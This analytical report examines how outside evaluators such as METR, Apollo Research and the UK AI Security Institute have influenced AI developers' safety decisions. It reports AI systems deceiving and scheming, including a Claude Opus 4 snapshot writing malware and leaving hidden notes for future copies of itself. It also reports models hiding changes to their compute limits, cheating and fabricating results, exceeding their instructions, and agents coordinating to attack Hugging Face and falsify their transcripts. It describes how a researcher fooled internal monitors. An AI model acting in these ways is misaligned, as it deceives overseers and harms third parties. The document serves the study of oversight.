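This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known about the faults, and it repaired them almost immediately after the report. A general tightening of security would be unlikely to produce that timing. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but it also had to admit that its own testing had missed a serious weakness. The influence was still limited, since OpenAI made a repair and kept the product on sale.

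The British institute focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI said that some of them led to engineering fixes, clearer policy enforcement and further training for its filters. That statement does not show how many reports led to no changes, or whether OpenAI had good reasons for setting those aside.

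Anthropic's account from the same month describes a larger change. Government testers had developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many different requests. Anthropic said it could have patched that one method but chose to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. If so, a specific fault convinced engineers that the design itself was weak and led to the kind of lasting change that general advice often fails to produce. No outsider has published a comparison of the safeguards before and after, so readers have only Anthropic's word for how much they improved.

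The AI Security Institute cites feedback on specific attacks as an example of how outside testing can make systems safer. Such feedback works well partly because it requires little of the developer, which doesn't have to agree that its model is dangerous or postpone a launch.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Advice against releasing a model is much harder for a developer to act on. Executives have to make that decision, and following the advice may mean losing customers or falling behind a competitor. The clearest public example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025.

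Apollo Research tested a version of Claude Opus 4 saved before development was complete, to see whether it would scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims that conflict with what its developer or user wants. Apollo gave the model a goal and placed it in situations where deceiving people would help it reach that goal.

Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other advanced model it had studied. In some cases, the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised against deploying the snapshot, either to customers or within Anthropic, because it considered the rate of deception too high.

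Anthropic wrote that this largely matched its own observations. It had also noticed that the snapshot followed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) much too readily, and it attributed most of the behaviour to this defect. The examples Apollo had shared all came from extreme scenarios in which the system prompt included an instruction to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training data, restored the data, and reported that later versions were far less deceptive in similar tests.

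The system card does not report a second test by Apollo. The evidence that the released model was better therefore came from Anthropic, which could measure the improvement but also had a commercial reason to find one. Apollo already had the tests, so repeating them on the final version would probably have taken much less work than the original evaluation. The results would have given readers independent evidence of whether the model had improved, and given Anthropic a reason to delay the release if it had not.

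Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in that it never sold the version Apollo tested. This is weak evidence of Apollo's influence, because companies don't normally release unfinished snapshots and Anthropic had found the underlying defect itself. Apollo may have made the repair more urgent by confirming the problem with different tests. The effect easiest to credit to Apollo is on the document, from which Anthropic's customers and critics learned that an outsider had advised against deploying an earlier version.

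Evidence of deception does not always lead to such advice or to a delay. A month earlier, The Decoder reported, Apollo had found worrying behaviour in OpenAI's o3. In one test, the model had a limit of 100 units of computing, but it raised the allowance for part of its task to 500 and concealed the change. OpenAI published such findings and released o3.

### METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

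In 2026, METR evaluated two models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic gave it access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, as METR (2026) reported that September.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing period | METR gives no number of days | 10 business days |
| Access | The final version, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire | API access for capability testing, using five tasks |
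| Main questions | How long a software task can the model complete? Could it fully automate AI research? | Would the model dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic? Had AI already done so while Anthropic was developing it? |
| Judgement on the developer's threshold | The model does not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement | METR did not set out to check compliance with any threshold |
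| Control of the text | OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved it | METR wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off the final version |

METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model's cheating made the result very hard to interpret. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if METR counted every attempt to cheat as a failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted those attempts as successes.

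Discarding the attempts didn't help much either, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well have been right, but it depended partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI's system card also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and invented research results, according to R&D World.

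METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour and that the company had disclosed it. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. It also warned that if a later model seemed to misbehave less, that model might just be better at avoiding detection. Evaluators could not distinguish the two cases with a conventional pre-deployment evaluation, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

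Twenty-five days after METR published that warning, its researcher began examining OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. The timing is consistent with OpenAI having acted on the advice, but the two organisations may have arranged the exercise before the warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July also gave OpenAI a separate, strong reason to worry about monitoring.

Both developers had a say in the published text. METR said OpenAI's review was meant to catch confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions that depended on information not yet public. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

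Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI, and added that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. Such a doubling corresponds to one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. METR had collected evidence on the same subject but had not tried to check whether the company had crossed a threshold. A reader who saw only the system card's summary could easily take "consistent" to mean that METR had confirmed Anthropic's judgement.

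On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented better evidence, from a much deeper investigation inside the company. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Six weeks earlier, the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card had been a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

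The two estimates are compatible, since "at least 1.5" includes 2 and the later estimate covered newer internal models. But the later one is much more directly relevant to the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. By then, Opus 5.5 had been on sale for more than six weeks.

### How late access limits advice

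By the time an evaluator receives the final version of a model, the developer has done most of the expensive work. It can still correct the system card, strengthen a filter, restrict who may use the model or postpone the launch. Changing the model's behavior may require more training and another round of testing, which the developer has to weigh against promises to customers and pressure from competitors.

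Testing a snapshot of a model still in training avoids some of these difficulties, and the developer can still correct a bad tendency fairly easily at that stage. But the evaluation soon goes out of date, as happened with Claude Opus 4. A test of the final version describes what customers will get, but it comes when the developer is least willing to change the model. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both by testing an early version and repeating the important tests on the final one.

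Short testing periods make late access worse. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days, but METR spent three weeks on o3 in 2025 and had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Even the best-known evaluators sometimes have very little time. These cases involve different companies and different kinds of access, so they don't show that testing periods are shrinking.

The AI Security Institute's quickest tier of testing takes one or two weeks, including time to check the results and write the report, and a worrying result requires further weeks of work. Suppose an evaluator has access to a model for 10 business days and sees an alarming result on the sixth. It can warn the developer but probably can't say how serious the danger is before its access ends. The developer's executives must then either delay a valuable product on incomplete evidence or release it before the danger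 is understood.

An unclear test result does not currently stop a release. An evaluator cannot insist on more time, and the company may reasonably point out that the tests have not shown its model to be dangerous. METR's wide range of estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol gave no obvious support to anyone arguing for a delay. OpenAI began a limited launch of the model to "trusted partners" on June 26, as R&D World reported, and METR's summary appeared the same day. A limited launch at least leaves the company time to act on a warning before it offers the model more widely.

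Even a test completed well before launch may come too late, because developers often use their models internally first. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release does not adequately manage the risk. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 covered use inside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance when a model still in training overtakes the best existing ones.

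Outsiders can also advise on the developer's tests before the results are final. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm, and it asked METR and other experts to review how it tested this. Getting advice before release was especially important because OpenAI could not recall the models once people had downloaded them. The model card listed the recommendations OpenAI had adopted and those it had not. That October, METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

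A list of recommendations, each with the developer's answer, helps readers see which advice had an effect and which the company rejected. It can still make both sides look better than they should, since the easiest recommendations to adopt may be the least important, but it is much more informative than a statement that outside feedback was helpful.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has shown it will give up a release over test results. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attribute the decision to internal tests.

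The tests showed that the model had become less likely to abandon a difficult task but worse at staying within its instructions. It sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company planned to investigate the cause and continue refining the underlying model.

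Outsiders have trouble getting a developer to act on this kind of problem. OpenAI's own staff were better placed because they could test the model during development and compare it with earlier versions, and because the people who set the standard worked for the same company as those who decided on the launch. They also did not have to persuade anyone to accept an outsider's interpretation of the results.

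None of the press accounts mentions an external evaluator of GPT-6.1 Astra. Some mention the AI Security Institute's tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on its target's software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some runs the model continued even after it was told explicitly that the target was off limits.

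The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI could reasonably have believed that the released product, with its standard safeguards, was much less likely to behave as the model had in the tests. The institute had run the tests without those safeguards, and it acknowledged that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour.

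Outsiders may still have had an indirect effect. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and the British institute had found GPT-6 Astra exceeding its instructions. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for two similar faults, so the earlier findings could have led the company to test for them more thoroughly or judge them more strictly. But OpenAI also had many warnings of its own, including the attack on Hugging Face and an agent in training that got around its network restrictions on September 20. Crediting either evaluator with the decision would require evidence from inside the company, such as a record that OpenAI had changed its tests or its standard in response to their results.

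In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 "seemingly unilateral". Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

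## Reviewing a developer's own judgement of risk

A company that decides for itself whether to release a model also writes the argument that the model is safe enough. Outsiders can check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion without testing the model again. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports led to a few corrections that outsiders can trace. In the autumn of 2026, METR went further by making its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The estimate raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

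### How a review works

The developer drafts a risk report and gives the reviewer a fuller version than the public will see. The reviewer works out which claims the conclusion depends on, sends written questions about the weak ones and interviews staff who know the answers. If the developer revises the report in response, the reviewer may read the new version. The reviewer then explains in a published document where it agrees and disagrees, usually after the developer has checked the text.

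Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will attempt serious sabotage in the coming year, and a 10% chance that its monitoring would miss the attempt. It therefore puts the risk of undetected sabotage at 0.1%. The reviewer asks how much of the model's activity the monitoring covers, and an engineer says about half. An attempt in the other half would always go unnoticed, so the chance of missing one is 55% and the risk is 0.55%. The reviewer's question has raised the estimate more than fivefold without any tests.

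These figures are invented. Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words such as "very low" and "low", which is understandable when nobody can estimate the probabilities well, but verbal ratings make it harder to tell how much a single weak claim matters.

A reviewer can also use its own evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 using its own measurement of the model's time horizon, early results from several unreleased evaluations, and non-public evidence from Anthropic. METR had not measured the time horizon for the review, but the work had given it an impression of what recent Claude models can do and how often they cheat.

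Sometimes an evaluator can test one of the report's claims directly. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described how its researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring system from the inside, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, presumably because a model does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read.

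In 2025, METR distinguished this kind of review from a full assessment, in which the outsider builds its own case for how dangerous a model is. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

Even an honest developer cannot tell a reviewer about a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and revised its earlier judgement of the related risk, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's reviews covered other risks, but a reviewer of the written argument about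 biological weapons would probably have missed the gap too, unless it had asked for records showing where the filters were running.

### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

The first review produced the clearest correction. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this conclusion would hold for future models within a certain scope. The argument relied partly on the new models being similar to earlier ones, so Anthropic told METR how much more computing had gone into them, a figure the public could not check.

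METR agreed with the overall conclusion. It also said that its follow-up questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor reliably. This was useful to learn because Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on being able to read a model's reasoning. The account is METR's own, but it is specific, and Anthropic could easily have disputed it. METR did not say whether Anthropic then changed its training.

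In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Anthropic rewrote parts of its argument in the three weeks between them, during the review. METR's comments probably prompted some of these changes, though Anthropic may have planned others anyway. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. METR published an appendix on how its two reviews differed, which helps readers see which of its judgements changed with the new text.

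METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought this provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

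Considering only full automation could have made the whole argument misleading. A company can show that its models can't replace its researchers even if those researchers are making much faster progress by using the models. Several weaknesses in a survey are fairly easy to fix, but correcting this omission requires rebuilding the argument.

Anthropic addressed acceleration directly in its next report, on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, although not yet twice as fast. METR's criticism in May may be part of the reason Anthropic addressed it. But Anthropic was already monitoring its research for signs of acceleration, and METR's updated review lists that monitoring among the evidence behind the February report. The models had also improved by August, so Anthropic would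 have had more to say about acceleration even without METR.

Anthropic's August report also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR published its review of that section on October 20, more than two months later, so the review itself cannot have caused the new rating.

In the October review, the developer also influenced its reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. After feedback from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but its conclusions did not change. Such feedback can make a review more accurate, since the developer knows more about its own systems than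 the reviewer does. It can also soften criticism, so it helps that METR told readers what had changed.

### Two years of progress in one

The disputed threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI would be helping the company make two years of progress in one. It serves as an early warning because, if models improve much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before the company has prepared for them. METR warns that such abilities could emerge suddenly.

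This threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, which can rise much less than the output of individual researchers. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate individual output from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output in each of several standard economic models. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

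Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's progress may not have doubled. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it. The eightfold increase in code could also include a lot that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR did the calculation with Anthropic's private figures and got 1.97, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its threshold.

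The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure. METR's later estimate of the speedup had a margin of error of several tenths in either direction. If Anthropic's uncertainty was anywhere near that large, it could not tell from its data which side of the threshold it was on. The company could have published the figure and said that it might already have crossed the threshold.

According to ETV Bharat, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its review of that report, METR judged that the catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. These two judgements are compatible because research can speed up well before the models it produces are dangerous.

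### METR's estimate of the speedup

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic. It had enough data to make its own estimate, whereas before it had only reviewed the company's argument.

The data included benchmark scores for internal models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, computing use, headcount, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, although the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis.

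METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate, based on all its evidence and limited to well-specified tasks, was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the benchmark result much more closely than the overall estimate.

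The figure of 1.9 comes from an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so that models can be compared over several years even as new tests replace ones that have become too easy. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 in October 2023 and 120 in October 2025, a gain of 10 points a year. By October 2026 the best model scores 139, a gain of 19 points in one year, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR's calculation works on the same principle but uses many models and allows for statistical noise.

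The speedup depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. In the example, if the company's progress until 2025 was unusually slow and its normal rate was 13 points a year, the speedup would be only about 1.5. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speedup also looks smaller when analysts compare Anthropic with other developers instead of with its own past. Rodriguez reports METR's explanations that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

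The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, which finished training between July and October. An outsider working only with released models could have reached a lower figure without making any error in the calculation.

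Benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to specify or grade, in which case the index overstates their progress. The index could also understate their progress. Rodriguez notes that AI scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

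NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty among METR's staff about what the evidence meant, but METR still concluded that the rate of improvement had doubled. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, since METR apparently was not trying to confirm something it already believed.

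### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but called this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI added 80% of the earlier rate, so without the other causes the pace would be about 1.8 times that rate.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require AI to have doubled the pace by itself. Automation only has to account for much of the increase, and 80% would easily be enough. Whether the pace has doubled is more doubtful, because METR's range begins at 1.3.

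METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, which ruled out the most obvious alternative. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Both arguments work by elimination, so they depend on the list of alternatives being complete. METR could have missed a cause, or several small causes could together explain the acceleration.

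The timing gives some further support. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so that coincidence is weak evidence. The acceleration continued during 2026 as Anthropic's staff used the models more, which is better evidence.

In informal polls on Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought. It had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in the February report, and it applied a similar standard here even though the polls supported its own conclusion.

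Interviews gave METR a better idea of what the models were doing. Staff said they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that it was not yet making the most important contributions to training by itself. One researcher said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. This could speed up research a great deal, but an interview cannot show by how much.

METR considered whether shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, though it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident. Future bottlenecks matter because the threshold in Anthropic's policy covers expected as well as observed progress. Even if the pace in October was slightly below twice the earlier rate, Anthropic could still meet the threshold if it expected its next models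 to push the pace above double.

### Toby Ord's lower estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the same benchmark scores could reflect a speedup of only about 1.4 times. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A straight line drawn through scores that include such a jump will be steeper than the underlying trend.

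In the earlier example, the company gained 19 points in the latest year. If 5 of those came from a single unusually large training run, the other 14 would be a speedup of 1.4. The company did gain all 19 points, but it could not count on gaining those 5 again the following year.

METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this. A company's computing power can grow steadily over the long term while the company uses an unusually large share of it on one model, and scores would then jump.

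METR repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a figure of around 2. That makes the result unlikely to have come from one odd benchmark or one arbitrary choice. But if METR drew the trend through Mythos in every version without allowing for a jump, every version could have the problem Ord describes.

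Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. He argues that the newer, unreleased models rule this out, because scores kept rising quickly after the step. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that progress has accelerated at all. But Ord's figure still implies a 40% faster pace, so scores could have kept rising faster than before without doubling their earlier rate.

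The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies differently, saying that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR likewise said that the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. Both statements may be true, but readers have to trust METR on the point in dispute, and Ord can't offer another interpretation of evidence he hasn't seen.

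An outsider can partly test the conclusion with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. This is modest support for METR, since he didn't have the most informative data.

Most of the published estimates differ because of the models they include or the way they treat Mythos:

| Speedup | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's August risk report | Models up to July 15 |
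| 1.97 | METR's calculation, as reported by Rodriguez | Anthropic's private figures |
| At least 1.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's estimate in September |
| 1.7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Fewer unreleased models than in METR's index calculation |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's assessment in November | Benchmark index, including the newest internal models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's assessment in November | All the evidence, much of it unpublished |
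| About 1.4 | Toby Ord | Benchmark scores, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos |

Ord's estimate of 1.4 lies just outside the confidence interval of METR's index calculation. That does not refute it, because the interval covers chance variation in the scores but not the possibility that METR's way of drawing the trend is wrong. METR's broader range, which also reflects its doubts about the method, includes Ord's estimate.

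The choice between 1.4 and 2 matters most for the threshold, because at 1.4 Anthropic would still be well short of it on observed progress. The choice matters less as a warning about where AI research is heading, since both numbers mean that a developer is improving its models considerably faster than a year ago. Ord's objection concerns the size of the acceleration more than its cause.

### Anthropic's filings and its response

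Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked on its assessment. It filed the public version of its registration statement on October 26, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In early November, before METR published, another filing reportedly said that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold for research speed.

METR's assessment appeared on November 5. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had now crossed its own warning threshold, having previously said that progress was below a factor of 2. It cited the current pace of its research and what it expected from its next models.

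Rodriguez reports that by then Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. The company plans to have much stronger protections at this threshold, including security against the world's best-resourced hackers and thorough monitoring of its own AI development. On November 5, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had also promised new steps to strengthen safety and security.

If Anthropic builds those protections because it has acknowledged crossing the threshold, the acknowledgement will have led to a substantial change. So far, the documented change is in what the company tells the public, which does not in itself make a model harder to steal. Neither McCandlish's statement nor the filing as Rodriguez describes it commits Anthropic to slowing its research or delaying a model.

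### How much METR caused

The early-November filing came before METR published its assessment, so the publication cannot have caused it. But METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, and Anthropic must have read METR's draft before November 5 because it redacted parts of the draft. The draft was about 100 pages long and covered the same question as the filing. The people who wrote the filing could have known METR's conclusions, or at least the direction of its work.

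METR had also raised the subject much earlier. Its May review criticised Anthropic for overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and Kwa published his estimate in July. Anthropic then gave METR far more data than was needed to answer those criticisms. McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If so, Anthropic was already worried about the issue when it invited METR to investigate.

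Anthropic also had most of what it needed to reach the same conclusion alone. It owned the data and had developed the index, and METR believed that the two researchers it worked with most closely knew more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 and of 1.7 in its system cards. As new models finished training in the autumn, its staff would probably have seen the estimate approach 2 even without METR.

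The company had other reasons to be open about it. A business about to sell shares must legally tell investors about important facts. Faster research also attracts investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the October filing, and says Anthropic claimed it would lose to its rivals without such AI. Admitting that AI had doubled the pace of research was awkward for Anthropic's safety commitments, but it also suggested that the business plan was working.

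METR probably had more influence on when and how plainly Anthropic acknowledged crossing the threshold than on whether it eventually did so. The assessment gave Anthropic's researchers a reason to collect the evidence in one place and defend their interpretation to outsiders. Anthropic also knew that METR would publish its main conclusions. If Anthropic had repeated after November 5 that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, readers could have immediately compared that claim with METR's estimate.

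This account is plausible, but the public record doesn't establish it. Anthropic's lawyers may have drafted the warning before they heard from METR, or added it after reading METR's draft. The filing's earlier drafts, and the date METR's conclusions reached the people writing it, would show which happened.

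## Investigating incidents after they happen

When an AI system does real damage, its developer has the logs and the engineers to find out what happened. But it also has an interest in the answer, because a company would generally rather blame a faulty setting than the way it trained its model, and the two explanations call for different repairs. An outside investigator can write an independent account, reach its own finding about the causes, and make recommendations that others can follow up.

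### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit flaws in software. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity after a security alert on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

The Decoder reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results. METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

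On July 29 OpenAI agreed to a narrower arrangement and let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for two days. It invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

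OpenAI also set the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

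Under these terms, METR could describe what the agents did and what they seemed to be trying to achieve, but it could not trace the behaviour back to training. Nobody had asked it for recommendations.

### Were the records complete?

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI added about 200 more at their request. It also gave them a full copy of the message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. A developer's selection can mislead unintentionally, because staff tend to pick the transcripts they already consider important.

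The team tested the selection of transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find which agent had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts METR had been using to reconstruct the attack covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

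OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board and gave METR 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR matched 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to an agent in its records. It concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a project stage, was an agent that had organised much of the others' work. If OpenAI had ended the exercise after two days as planned, METR would have had only its first draft, in which it warned that it could draw no confident conclusions.

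### Scale and motive

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a specified vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without using the vulnerabilities. But they had also read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut.

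METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

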